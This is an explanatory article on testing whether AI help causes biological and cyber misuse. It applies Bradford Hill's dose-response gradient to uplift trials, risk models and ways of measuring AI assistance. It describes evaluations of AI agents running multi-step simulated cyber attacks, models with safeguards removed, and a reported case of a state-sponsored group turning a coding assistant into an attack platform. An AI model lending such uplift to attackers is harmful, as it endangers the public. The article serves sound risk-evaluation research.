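# Testing whether AI assistance causes misuse: the biological gradient applied to biological and cyber attempts

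## Hill's biological gradient and the claim about AI misuse

A biological gradient, or dose-response relationship, is a pattern in which an outcome becomes more frequent as an exposure increases. Epidemiologists look for one when they suspect that an exposure causes a disease. If smoking causes lung cancer, heavy smokers should die of it more often than light smokers, and light smokers more often than nonsmokers. In principle, researchers can apply the same test to the claim that help from artificial intelligence (AI) models leads to more harmful biological and cyber attacks. The exposure is then the help that a person or population receives from AI, and the dose is the amount of that help on some stated measure.

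### The 1965 lecture

Austin Bradford Hill, an English statistician who had worked with Richard Doll on smoking and lung cancer, did much to make the gradient well known. In January 1965 he gave the president's address at the first meeting of the Section of Occupational Medicine of the Royal Society of Medicine in London. Hill (1965), in *The Environment and Disease*, addressed a problem that doctors in industry often faced. They could see that a respiratory illness was common among workers who breathed a certain dust, but they had to decide when the evidence justified saying that the dust caused it.

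Hill assumed that the association was already clear-cut and too large to put down to chance, and he declined to discuss the philosophy of causation. He said the decisive question for a doctor who wants to prevent disease is whether changing the suspected feature of the environment will change how often the undesirable event occurs.

Höfler (2005), in *The Bradford Hill considerations on causality*, interprets this as a counterfactual idea of cause, which compares what happened to a person with what would have happened to the same person, at the same time, under a different exposure. Nobody can observe both outcomes, so investigators compare groups of people, and the comparison is fair only if the groups are alike in the relevant ways. Shimonovich, Pearce and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing causality in epidemiology*, state more exactly that the unexposed group, had it been exposed, must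 have had the same risk as the exposed group.

Hill offered nine "viewpoints" from which to study an association before calling it causal:

1. Strength: the outcome is much more common among exposed people than among others.
2. Consistency: different investigators find the association in different places, circumstances and times.
3. Specificity: the association holds for particular people and particular diseases, and not for everything.
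4. Temporality: the exposure comes before the outcome.
5. Biological gradient: the outcome becomes more frequent as the exposure increases.
6. Plausibility: the biology of the day offers a way for the exposure to cause the outcome.
7. Coherence: a causal reading does not conflict with generally known facts about the disease.
8. Experiment: the outcome becomes rarer when somebody reduces the exposure.
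9. Analogy: a similar exposure is already known to have a similar effect.

Textbooks often call these the Bradford Hill criteria, but Hill never used the word "criteria", as Phillips and Goodman (2004) point out in *The missed lessons of Sir Austin Bradford Hill*. He said that no viewpoint could give indisputable evidence for or against a cause, and that none was indispensable. Höfler corrects him on temporality, because in a single person a cause must come before its effect. Hill meant the viewpoints to help answer one question, whether some other explanation fits the facts as well as cause and effect does, or better. Some people still treat them as a checklist. Rosner (2015) describes American lawyers who invoke the nine points to persuade judges to disqualify the other side's expert witnesses.

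### The gradient in the smoking data

Hill illustrated the gradient with the death rate from lung cancer among doctors. The first two columns of figures below are his. The third shows each of the other rates minus the rate for non-smokers.

| Cigarettes smoked daily | Lung cancer deaths per 1,000 per year | Ratio to non-smokers | Extra deaths per 1,000 per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 1 | 0 |
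| 1–14 | 0.57 | 8 | 0.50 |
| 15–24 | 1.39 | 20 | 1.32 |
| 25 or more | 2.27 | 32 | 2.20 |

Of the last two columns, Hill said, the differences are needed to work out how many deaths smoking adds, but the ratios are far more informative about whether smoking is the cause. Even among the heaviest smokers, only about 2 in 1,000 died of lung cancer in a given year. A rare outcome can still show a very steep gradient, which matters for studying rare events like biological attacks.

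Hill thought that the steady rise added "a very great deal" to the plain fact that smokers die of lung cancer more often than non-smokers. If a study compares only smokers with non-smokers, any other habit or trait that distinguishes smokers might explain the deaths. When it compares four groups ordered by how much they smoke, a rival explanation has to involve something that also varies with the number of cigarettes, and Hill argued that anything so closely tied to smoking ought to be easy to find. The case would have been weaker, though not necessarily lost, if light smokers had died more often than heavy ones, because a causal account would then have needed a more complicated relationship. Hill preferred a simple curve because it has a simple explanation. Real causes can produce other shapes, so anyone testing the AI claim has to decide beforehand which shape to expect.

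Hill warned that in a dusty trade, one would expect more disease where there is more dust, but a satisfactory measure of the dust is often hard to find. He said investigators should look for a gradient anyway. Cigarette smoking is unusually easy to measure because smokers can count their cigarettes, but help from an AI model has no such natural unit.

Later epidemiologists have trusted the gradient less than Hill did, mainly because of confounding, in which a third factor affects both the dose and the outcome and so distorts the association between them. In a simplified example from Shimonovich and colleagues, overcrowded housing leads people to drink more and also exposes them to tuberculosis. Drinking and disease both increase with crowding, so tuberculosis rises step by step with alcohol even if drinking has no effect on the disease. The statistician R. A. Fisher had raised this kind of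 objection to the smoking evidence.

Shimonovich and colleagues conclude that a gradient may be worth less than people commonly think, but GRADE, the most widely used system for rating medical evidence, still rates non-randomised studies higher when they show one. Höfler points out that each step on the dose scale is a separate causal comparison, so the four smoking groups involve three comparisons, each of which can be biased in its own way. More steps make the test more rigorous, but they also give the investigator more chances to go wrong.

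With AI misuse, the most obvious third factor is intent. People who intended harm before receiving any AI help, or motivated users, have more reason than others to seek help from a model and are also more likely to mount an attack. Attacks could therefore rise with AI use even if the models' answers were worthless. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns more generally that people who take up AI may simply be more motivated, which alone can make AI look effective. Random assignment removes this problem because chance, rather than motive, determines each person's dose of AI help.

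### Evidence and action

Hill ended his lecture by discussing when to act on evidence. He said that a scientist should judge evidence without regard to the consequences, but that the strength of evidence needed to justify an intervention depends on the intervention. Relatively slight evidence might justify restricting a drug for morning sickness, since a mistake would do no great harm. Fair evidence might justify replacing a probably carcinogenic oil in a workplace. Only very strong evidence would justify making people burn a fuel they dislike, or give up cigarettes and fatty food.

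The first example is less convincing today. Phillips and Goodman object that Hill dismissed the wishes of the women who wanted the drug and merely asserted that they would lose little without it. They still think the principle behind the example may be his most important lesson, which is to weigh the expected gains and losses of each action and not to wait for statistical proof when little would be lost by acting. In their example, officials could reasonably ban an easily replaced chemical if there were a 50% chance that it was harmful.

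By the same reasoning, a developer could start keeping better records of suspicious use on fairly weak evidence that AI causes attacks. Blocking a whole field of biology would require much more evidence, because it would take a useful tool away from many legitimate researchers.

### From access to harm

AI assistance can lead to harm through several steps. A person has access to a model, uses it for a harmful project, and performs better as a result, which is called uplift. The person then makes an attempt, meaning a real effort to cause biological or cyber harm, whether or not it succeeds. If the attempt succeeds, the amount of harm can vary. The sequence can stop at any step. A person with access may never ask for help, may ask and get nothing that a search engine would not have supplied, or may learn a great deal and never act on it.

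The order can also vary. A person might make an attempt only because he expects a model to help, then find that it does not.

Uplift needs the most careful definition. Here it means the improvement in a person's performance on a task with AI help, compared with the same task done with other available tools. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, use the same comparison and propose to express it as a ratio:

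U = performance with AI ÷ performance without AI

A value of 1 means no uplift, and a value of 5 means that people do five times as well with AI. If people without AI cannot do the task at all, the ratio becomes infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a sign of a new capability that deserves the closest scrutiny. The group without AI represents what people could do if the model were unavailable, so they must keep their search engines and manuals. Otherwise, the ratio will overstate the uplift.

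The meaning of "uplift" is less settled elsewhere. *Principles and Guidelines* finds that leading organisations contradict one another: some count any gain in human performance, others count only help to people who mean harm, and OpenAI has applied the word to gains between versions of a model. A pilot study, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), calls uplift poorly defined and hard to turn into a measurement, though clearer once a study describes a specific actor's motives and resources.

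The later steps of the chain can also be put as a calculation. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, build their estimates of cyber risk from four quantities. In simplified form:

expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

AI could change any of the four. People who say that AI increases misuse may therefore be claiming that it raises performance among those who try, that it raises the number who try, or that it raises the number of successful attacks. The following example uses invented numbers to show how some of these claims can be true while others are false.

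| Invented case | Attempts | Chance of success | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 100 | 10% | 10 |
| AI doubles each attacker's chance | 100 | 20% | 20 |
| AI doubles the number of attempts | 200 | 10% | 20 |
| AI doubles each attacker's chance, but fear of detection halves the attempts | 50 | 20% | 10 |
| AI doubles the attempts, but all the newcomers fail | 200 | 5% | 10 |

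Most of the published evidence is about performance. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested 57 people with little knowledge of biology on computer-based biology tasks, some of whom had help from large language models (LLMs). A later review of such studies, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), reports that the novices with AI help were 4.16 times as accurate, which is a substantial uplift. But the researchers chose how many people would take part, so we can't tell from the result whether AI leads more people to attempt attacks. We also can't infer the number of successful attacks from it, as the fourth row of invented numbers shows.

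Measuring how many people try would require different evidence, including a count of attackers and an estimate of how many there would have been without AI. The existing evidence is mostly case files. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*, summarises a report by the AI developer Anthropic on misuse of its own models, including by a state-sponsored group that turned a coding assistant into a platform for attacks. Such cases prove that people try to misuse AI, but they don't show how many of those people would have attacked anyway with other tools. Even a well-established rise in attempts would not be evidence of better performance, because the newcomers might be inept.

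Finally, a rise in successful attacks does not by itself show what caused it. In the invented table, the total doubles from 10 to 20 once through greater skill and once through greater numbers, and an observer who saw only the totals could not tell which had happened. Weaker defences could produce the same rise with no change in the attackers. Anyone reporting a gradient therefore has to state whether the misuse outcome is attempts, successful attacks or the resulting harm.

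### How far the idea has reached AI misuse

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have plotted real biological or cyber misuse against a measured dose of AI help. Several works come close in different ways.

Two of the papers use epidemiology for purposes other than studying AI misuse. *AI Epidemiology* (Tempest-Walters, 2025) cites Hill and the smoking gradient, but the outcome it studies is a faulty AI answer that a doctor or loan officer overrides. *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is about health and discusses how AI can confound or alter the relationships that epidemiologists study.

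The human trials measure performance, and most compare access to a model with no access, so they have only two doses, enough to detect an effect but not to draw a curve. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), which reports a laboratory trial, comments on "dose-response", but for recruited novices rather than real attempts. In cyber security, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) finds that the AI of April 2026 made offensive skills much more widely available than the models of 2025 had, but this does not show how many people have taken up those skills.

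Murray and colleagues come closest to showing a gradient, but theirs is estimated rather than observed. They built nine models of cyber attack, each starting from a baseline with little or no AI. They asked how the number of attackers, the attempts, the chance of success and the damage would change as AI systems scored higher on two standard tests of hacking ability. Nine security experts supplied the estimates for one model, in two rounds with a discussion in between. For the other eight, language models simulated the experts. In seven of the nine models, the estimated risk was above the baseline with the AI then available, and significantly higher again with an AI that could reliably solve every task in the tests.

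The result has the form of a dose-response curve, with test scores as the dose and expected damage as the response. But the scores measure what a model can do, not how much help anyone received, and the damage figures are expert judgements rather than records of attacks. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions. The experts' disagreements may be more instructive than the totals. Their estimates varied much more for the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than for the chance that an attack succeeds.

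## Predicting the curve before looking at the data

The tester has to write down the expected curve before seeing the data. Otherwise, they can read almost any result as support for a causal effect. If attacks rise steadily with AI help, that is the gradient Hill described. If they stay flat and then jump, perhaps the help had to reach some minimum before it was useful. If they fall, perhaps bad advice ruined some of the attacks. Any of these explanations could be right, but a result doesn't support a claim that would fit every other possible result equally well.

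Höfler argues that a theory about k levels of exposure must predict k − 1 differences between them. He also repeats the statisticians Cox and Wermuth's point that a relationship predicted in advance is much more convincing than one explained afterwards, when a plausible story is easy to find. Fedak, Bernal and colleagues (2015) similarly warn in *Applying the Bradford Hill criteria in the 21st century* that researchers with many kinds of evidence to choose from can interpret Hill's viewpoints to fit whatever data they have.

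### Four curves and reasons to expect them

A causal effect need not rise steadily with the dose. Fedak and colleagues say that a steady rise oversimplifies most causal relationships, and that the shape of the curve can vary between studies with the population and the outcome. Höfler adds that some theories imply a gradient and others do not. He cites research on asthma patients that found no relationship between the dose of inhaled corticosteroids and lung function, although the drugs presumably have an effect.

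The table shows four possible curves for AI help, using invented numbers of successes per 100 people.

| Curve | No AI help | Low dose | Medium dose | High dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
| Threshold | 10 | 10 | 10 | 40 |
| Saturating | 10 | 38 | 40 | 40 |
| Non-monotonic | 10 | 5 | 20 | 40 |

All four rows start at 10 and end at 40, so a trial that compared only the first and last doses would get the same result in each.

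A linear curve makes sense when the work consists of many similar, separate tasks and each bit of help completes one more. If a model drafts twice as many fraudulent messages for a criminal, the criminal may send twice as many. The number of attempts can keep growing this way, but the chance of success cannot rise in a straight line forever because it cannot exceed 100%.

A threshold appears when a person lacks an essential skill, because help with everything else achieves nothing until the model can also supply that skill. Thresholds occur in biology too. Fedak and colleagues describe how the body removes cells damaged by a little asbestos, so disease begins only when the damage exceeds what the body can clear.

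Two cyber studies by the research organisation RAND fit this pattern. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, gave half of 157 people access to 2025 AI models. Almost nobody finished the harder simulated attacks, with or without AI. Sperisen and colleagues gave the same challenges to AI agents in 2026, and the agents solved each one in under an hour. Together the results look like a flat stretch followed by a steep rise, but they are not two points on one dose scale, because the people in the earlier study did the work with a chatbot's advice, while the agents did nearly all of it.

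Thresholds also differ between people, because people lack different skills. A graph for a whole population may therefore rise gradually even if each person's chance of success jumps at a single threshold.

A saturating curve rises and then levels off, because more help makes no difference to someone who can already do the task. A tester who looks only at doses on the plateau will see a flat line and may miss a large effect at lower doses. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* found large gains on most of its tasks, but on one long virology exercise the novices with AI averaged 0.534 and those without it 0.582, a difference that was not significant. The researchers suspect that the models had little to add because every participant had been given the key scientific paper. That explanation is uncertain, because part of the instructions was also accidentally omitted and some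 models refused to help.

A non-monotonic curve changes direction. One example from toxicology is hormesis, in which a low dose stimulates a response and a high dose inhibits it, giving a J- or U-shaped curve. AI help could produce a dip if its wrong answers mislead novices. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices in a laboratory may not know enough to recognise a wrong answer or ask the right follow-up question.

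*Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) found that misleading AI advice lowered accuracy from a baseline of 51% to 34% among non-experts judging art, and from 51% to 44% among professionals in a dermatology task. These figures cover only cases where the AI was wrong, so they can't be used to judge whether its advice does more harm than good overall. In the art task, the people who best resisted bad advice also tended to get fewer answers right when the AI was correct.

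Help can even reduce accuracy when the AI's evidence is sound. In a model by Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, a person answers a yes-or-no question by combining her own evidence with the AI's. If she doesn't notice that some of the AI's evidence is the same as hers, she counts it twice. For someone who ignores the overlap completely and gives the AI's evidence full weight, the model implies:

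chance of a correct answer = Φ[(h + a) ÷ √(2(h + a + 2λa))]

Here h measures how informative her own evidence is, a measures how informative the AI's evidence is, λ is the share of the AI's evidence that she already had, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the result into a probability. With invented values of h = 1 and λ = 0.8, she is right 76.0% of the time without AI (a = 0), 75.4% with a weak AI (a = 0.2), and 77.2% with a stronger one (a = 1).

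The dip is small, and it disappears if she had less than half of the AI's evidence. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) derives the same cutoff. Kong and colleagues analysed real data from 643 people answering multiple-choice questions, and AI help raised accuracy by 21 percentage points. A dip is possible but should not be the default prediction. That possibility is one reason *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* avoids "uplift" as its main term, since the word implies an improvement.

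The expected curve may also depend on skill. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) reports on a hacking contest in which elite teams with AI agents completed up to 4.1 times as many tasks, while less-skilled teams with agents did worse. The contest's organiser, a training company, supplied the data and did not assign AI to teams at random. Aguirre and colleagues found a hint of the opposite pattern. On their easiest attack, AI raised completion by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 among technical participants. A tester studying people of mixed ability should write down a separate curve for each skill level.

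### Six steps that must all succeed

Many attacks require several steps, and failure at any one ends the attempt. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) calculates the overall chance of success by multiplying the chances of success at each step, given that the earlier ones succeeded. It divides a biological attack into six stages.

Suppose an attempt has six equally difficult steps, and more AI help raises the chance of passing each step from 0.3 to 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The chance of completing all six is the chance per step raised to the sixth power. The table gives the results for 75 people at each dose. The chances per step are invented, and the other results are calculated from them.

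| Dose | Chance per step | Overall chance | Expected successes among 75 people | Chance that nobody succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0.3 | 0.07% | 0.05 | 95% |
| Low | 0.5 | 1.6% | 1.2 | 31% |
| Medium | 0.7 | 11.8% | 8.8 | Less than 0.01% |
| High | 0.9 | 53% | 39.9 | Practically zero |

The chance per step rises evenly, but the number of successes barely changes at first and then rises steeply. AI help makes success 21 times as likely at the second-lowest dose as at the lowest, but there is still about a one-in-three chance that the second group will have no more successes than the first. If nobody succeeds at the lowest dose, a one-sided Fisher's exact test reaches 5% significance only if at least five people succeed at the next dose, which would happen less than 1% of the time. This theory therefore predicts a flat result at low doses, so such a result cannot refute the effect.

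A trial would need roughly 500 people at each of the two lowest doses in the table to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between them. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues had about 75 people in each group, and far fewer of them finished than the planners had assumed.

Counting completed steps requires fewer participants. In the example, about 23 of the 75 people would pass the first step at the lowest dose and about 38 at the next, a difference that is much easier to detect. Hong and colleagues found that participants with AI were ahead of those without it at 21 of the 22 monitored steps, although no more of them completed the whole sequence. Passing early steps is a different outcome from completing the sequence, so the tester needs a separate prediction for it.

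The tester also has to choose whether to measure the increase as a ratio or a difference, because two people using different scales could disagree about where AI help matters most. As a ratio, the increase in the table is largest at the bottom, where success becomes 21 times as likely, and smallest at the top, where it becomes 4.5 times as likely. As a difference, the increase is 1.5 percentage points at the bottom and 41 at the top.

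The same arithmetic applies to AI agents that carry out long tasks alone. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) points out that once accuracy per step is high, a small improvement lets a model finish much longer tasks. An agent that is 90% accurate per step has at least an even chance of completing up to 6 steps in a row, while one that is 99% accurate has at least an even chance of completing up to 68. A curve can therefore steepen after a change that looks minor on a test of single steps.

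This simple calculation treats the steps as independent, but in actual attempts an early mistake can spoil everything that follows. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents and found that the typical error began about a fifth of the way through. In 72% of the runs, the agents had evidence against the error before they failed, and they usually ignored it. Because the sample contained only failures, it does not show how often agents recover. Anyone who can repair a mistake or try again will do better than the formula predicts. The cyber models in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* also simplify by treating each step as either a success or a failure, even though a partial success can affect later steps.

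AI may also help with only some of the steps. Anterola and colleagues argue that in biology it mainly lowers informational barriers, while other stages depend on physical work and hands-on skill. If AI improves three of the six steps and the other three stay at 0.3, the overall chance at the high dose is 2% rather than 53%, and even perfect help with the steps it improves could not raise it above 2.7%. A tester who expects such a bottleneck should predict a low plateau. The plateau will be higher if a difficult step can be done in more than one way, since two independent routes that each have a 30% chance give a combined chance of 51%. It could also rise over time, because Anterola and colleagues think laboratory automation and biological design tools are already lowering the physical barriers.

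Cancer researchers have reasoned similarly in the other direction, from the curve to the number of steps. Armitage and Doll (1954), in *The age distribution of cancer and a multi-stage theory of carcinogenesis*, discussed findings that death rates from cancer rose with about the sixth power of age between 25 and 74, so doubling a person's age multiplied the rate by about 64. As Weiss (2004) recounts in *Multistage carcinogenesis*, they inferred that six or seven separate events had to occur in a line of cells before a cancer appeared.

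That inference is risky. *The multistep pathogenic hypothesis of amyotrophic lateral sclerosis* tested the same idea on a disease of the nervous system and found that an exponential curve fitted the data better than the power law the theory predicts. It quotes Armitage's own warning that very different theories can fit the same data, and that choosing between them depends partly on how well they explain new data. A flat and then steep curve of AI misuse would likewise not prove that attackers had to pass six steps, because a single missing skill could produce a similar shape.

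### How informative a gradient is

Even a correctly predicted curve is only useful evidence if it would be unlikely without a causal effect. Bayes' rule expresses this as a calculation:

odds after the result = odds before × (chance of the result if there is an effect ÷ chance of the result if there is none)

The fraction is called the likelihood ratio. Suppose a causal effect would produce a visible rising curve with probability 0.8. Suppose also that unadjusted usage logs, AI companies' records of what people ask their models, would show a rising curve with probability 0.7 even without an effect, because motivated users may both seek more help and attack more often. In a trial that assigns the dose at random, that probability would be 0.05. These numbers are invented, and the last column assumes even odds beforehand.

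| Result | Chance if there is an effect | Chance if there is no effect | Probability of an effect afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising curve in usage logs | 0.80 | 0.70 | 53% |
| No rising curve in usage logs | 0.20 | 0.30 | 40% |
| Rising curve with a random dose | 0.80 | 0.05 | 94% |
| No rising curve with a random dose | 0.20 | 0.95 | 17% |

A rising curve in the logs has a likelihood ratio of only 1.14, so it raises the probability of a causal effect from 50% to 53%. A rising curve in the randomised trial has a ratio of 16. With these numbers, the absence of a curve in the logs is slightly more informative than its presence, because confounding makes a rise likely whether or not the effect exists. A starting probability of 10% would increase to 11% after a rising curve in the logs and to 64% after one in the trial.

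However, the two kinds of study may measure different effects. Researchers might link the logs to real attempts, while a trial would normally measure how well volunteers perform a task.

The calculation also shows that a match is weaker evidence when the tester chooses the curve after seeing the data. If a tester accepts any of the four shapes described above, and each has a 5% chance of appearing by luck, the chance of a false positive could be as high as 20%. A match in the randomised trial would then raise the probability of an effect to about 80% instead of 94%.

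The 0.8 in the table depends on the doses too. If the true curve resembles the six-step example and the trial includes only the two lowest doses, the chance of seeing a rise might be 10% or less. At 10%, a flat result would lower the probability of an effect only from 50% to 49%. Errors in measuring the dose can also weaken a test, because they tend to flatten a real curve.

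## Measuring the dose of AI help

Before plotting attacks against AI help, a tester needs a number for the help. At least five measures are possible, and they often disagree.

| Measure | What it captures | Who holds the data | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model capability | How well the model does on benchmarks, which are standard tests | Developers and outside evaluators, who publish many scores | Everyone who uses the model gets the same dose, however they use it |
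| Access | Whether a person has no model, a public one, or one with its safeguards removed | Researchers in a trial; elsewhere, companies with account records | People may not use what they have |
| Quantity used | Prompts, hours, or tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write) | The company running the model | People who are stuck may ask more |
| Useful help received | Correct answers that the person acted on | Nobody has all of it | It depends partly on the person's own skill |
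| Agent computation | How much work AI agents do alone, usually in tokens | The person running the agents and the company supplying the model | The same number of tokens achieves more with a better model |

Researchers running a trial can randomly assign a model, a level of access or a computing budget. They have much less control over how heavily participants use the model or how much it helps them. So even in a randomised trial, comparing heavy users with light users usually means comparing doses that the participants chose themselves.

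### Capability as the dose

Benchmark scores are cheap to obtain, while a trial with people can take months. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore propose predicting uplift from the scores, using a regression of this form:

uplift ratio = β₁ × score on benchmark 1 + β₂ × score on benchmark 2 + … + βₙ × score on benchmark n

Each β is the estimated change in the ratio when a model scores one point higher on that benchmark. As a hypothetical example, if β were 0.03 for a biology exam, a new model that scored 20 points higher than the last one would have a predicted ratio 0.6 higher. Developers would fit the equation to past trials and use it to screen new versions. They would run further human trials as spot checks, or when a prediction crossed a preset threshold. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using different benchmarks for biology and cyber security, since a test that predicts uplift in one may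 not predict it in the other.

In the equation, capability is the dose and uplift is the response. The uplift ratio is infinite when someone succeeds with AI and nobody succeeds without it. Vaccaro and colleagues call this a "novel-capability flag", which makes sense if the unaided people really could not have done the task. In a small trial, though, it may just be luck. If ten unaided people each have a 5% chance of success, there is a 60% chance that all of them fail, and a single success in the AI group then makes the ratio infinite. An ordinary regression can't use an infinite value, but leaving such trials out would discard the results that Vaccaro and colleagues consider most alarming. A tester can reduce the problem by scoring partial progress, which is less often zero, and by reporting the difference between the groups as well as the ratio.

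There is also little data to fit. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine public evaluations of language models on harmful tasks, but only five give usable ratios. There are nine of these ratios, ranging from 0.94 to 2.5. Three are for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had ratios of 2.1 and 1.5 in two evaluations of plans for acquiring biological weapons and 1.32 in a virology task. The model's benchmark scores can't explain the gap between the first two, so something else must, such as the participants, the grading or chance. The equation has no terms for these. Vaccaro and colleagues do advise researchers to specify or vary other conditions that affect uplift, including participants' familiarity with the model, the tools it can use and the computation it gets.

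*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) provides a test of model capability as a dose in ordinary office work. Merali randomly assigned more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers to one of 13 models or to no model, and measured capability partly by the computation used to train each model. On analytical tasks, the grades of models working alone rose by 0.51 points, on a scale up to 7, for each tenfold increase in training computation. People working with those models averaged about 4.35 whichever model they had, compared with 3.52 for people without AI.

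The best models alone scored above 6, so people with access to them were making the work worse, even though a grade of 5 would have doubled their pay. Each year of progress in the models cut the time per task by about 8%, but the quality of people's work stayed flat.

By contrast, an earlier paper also called *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2024) found that a tenfold increase in training computation raised grades by 0.18 standard deviations among 300 professional translators. The gains were four times larger for less skilled translators. How much people gain from more training computation seems to depend on the task and the person as well as the model.

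Biology novices using AI models sometimes scored lower than the best model did alone. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, the best model alone scored 0.492 on a molecular biology test, while novices using several models scored 0.253. A benchmark score is closer to a rough limit on the help available than to a measure of the help received. People exceed that limit on some tasks. On a broad exam of difficult questions, the novices with AI scored 0.278, while the best model alone scored 0.211.

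### Access, use and useful help

Access is the easiest dose to assign, but "with AI" and "without AI" don't describe it precisely enough. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* separates two kinds of access by timing. One group of non-experts had a model from the start of a planning exercise, while another planned without it on the first day and used it to revise their plans on the second. The researchers estimated uplift separately for each group, since a model may be better at starting a plan than at revising one, or the reverse.

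People can also have access to a model and not use it. Claude Opus 4 came out halfway through the *LLM Novice Uplift* study, and the researchers made it available to participants, but only 11% used it. Recording the dose as "access to the best model available" would have given the wrong value for nearly nine in ten participants.

Counting prompts or hours solves that problem but creates another, because long use can be a sign of either a lot of help or a lot of difficulty. In the same study, novices with AI improved over time on most of the tests, but their scores declined slightly on the long virology exercise, so an extra hour was not the same dose of help on every test.

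Useful help is closest to what the causal claim is about. It can be written as a product:

useful help = prompts × share answered × share of answers correct × share of correct answers acted on

An AI company can see the first two quantities, and experts can judge the third from the transcripts. Measuring the last requires watching what the person does. The pilot study *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* observed people carrying out a complex procedure with or without an AI model. It was too small to give statistically significant results, but its researchers still thought direct observation was worthwhile, partly because it helped them find points where controls might limit malicious use. Nobody can observe real attackers this way, so the amount of useful help they got will usually have to be reconstructed.

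Such a reconstruction can become circular. If investigators rate an answer as useful because the attack succeeded, their measure of the dose depends on the outcome, and they are almost guaranteed to find a gradient. The people grading the answers should not know whether the attack succeeded.

An invented example shows how much the choice of measure matters. User A is a novice using a leading public model. He asks many vague questions, which the model often refuses to answer, and he rarely follows its advice. He also leaves an agent running on a task that it never finishes. User B has more experience and runs an older model with its safeguards removed.

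| Measure | User A | User B | Higher dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | 80 | 60 | A |
| Access | Public model | Safeguards removed | B |
| Prompts | 300 | 100 | A |
| Useful answers | 300 × 40% × 75% × 10% = 9 | 100 × 100% × 60% × 60% = 36 | B |
| Agent tokens | 20 million | None | A |

If people like B attack more often than people like A, the attacks will rise with useful help and fall with prompts.

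Epidemiologists have seen reversals of this kind. Cooper, Powers and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and pitfalls in analyzing, reporting, and interpreting health effects*, describe research on silica dust and lupus, a disease of the immune system. Exposed people appeared to have 0.4 times the risk of others when the investigators inferred exposure from standard industry and occupation codes, but 2.9 times the risk when they used detailed job histories that included specific tasks. A tester with five measures of AI help should choose the main one before looking at the outcomes, and report all five regardless of the results.

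### Computation by agents

When an agent does most of the work, the person's prompts are a poor measure of the help, because somebody might type one instruction and leave the agent running for days. The computation the agent uses is a better measure, and there is already evidence of a dose-response curve for simulated attacks.

In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. The agents attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network and a 7-step attack on a simulated industrial control system. Performance rose in proportion to the logarithm of the computation used, with no plateau, so going from 10 million to 100 million tokens added about as much as going from 1 million to 10 million. On a linear scale, this curve seems to level off, so a tester should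 plot the dose on a logarithmic scale before concluding that the effect has saturated.

The same number of tokens can amount to different doses, however, depending on the model and the task. AISI found signs that some models use a large budget better than others. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports AISI's finding that extra computation helps most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code, and helps very little when feedback is missing or late. This is another reason to expect different curves in cyber security and in laboratory biology, where results can take days.

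The length of the task also changes what a token count means. According to The Decoder, AISI found that an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a human expert a minute, millions on an hour-long task, and billions on a week-long task. A limit of 5 million tokens might therefore be plenty for a short attack but far too low for a long one. A study that stops agents at a fixed limit may record a failure where a larger dose would have succeeded.

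### Doses that change during a study

Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 experts who had run or were running uplift studies, several on biological or cyber risk. One recurring problem was that the treatment changed. An expert planning a cyber study noticed that a model had started refusing many more requests, although its name was the same. Developers can alter a model's safety filters, hidden instructions or tools without telling anyone.

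When a developer updates a model during a trial, the damage to the results depends on who gets the update. If everyone with AI gets it at the same time, the trial can still fairly compare them with people without AI, but it measures the effect of a changing product instead of one fixed model. If some participants have the old version while others have the new one, people recorded as having the same dose have different ones. The experts wanted developers to guarantee fixed versions for the length of a study and to label both the model and its settings.

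Even if a study always offers the best public model, the dose changes as models improve. AISI cites results from METR, a research non-profit, which imply that the length of software tasks AI can complete has doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. At that rate, participants who joined at the end of a one-year study would have a model that could complete tasks about seven times as long as the first participants' model could.

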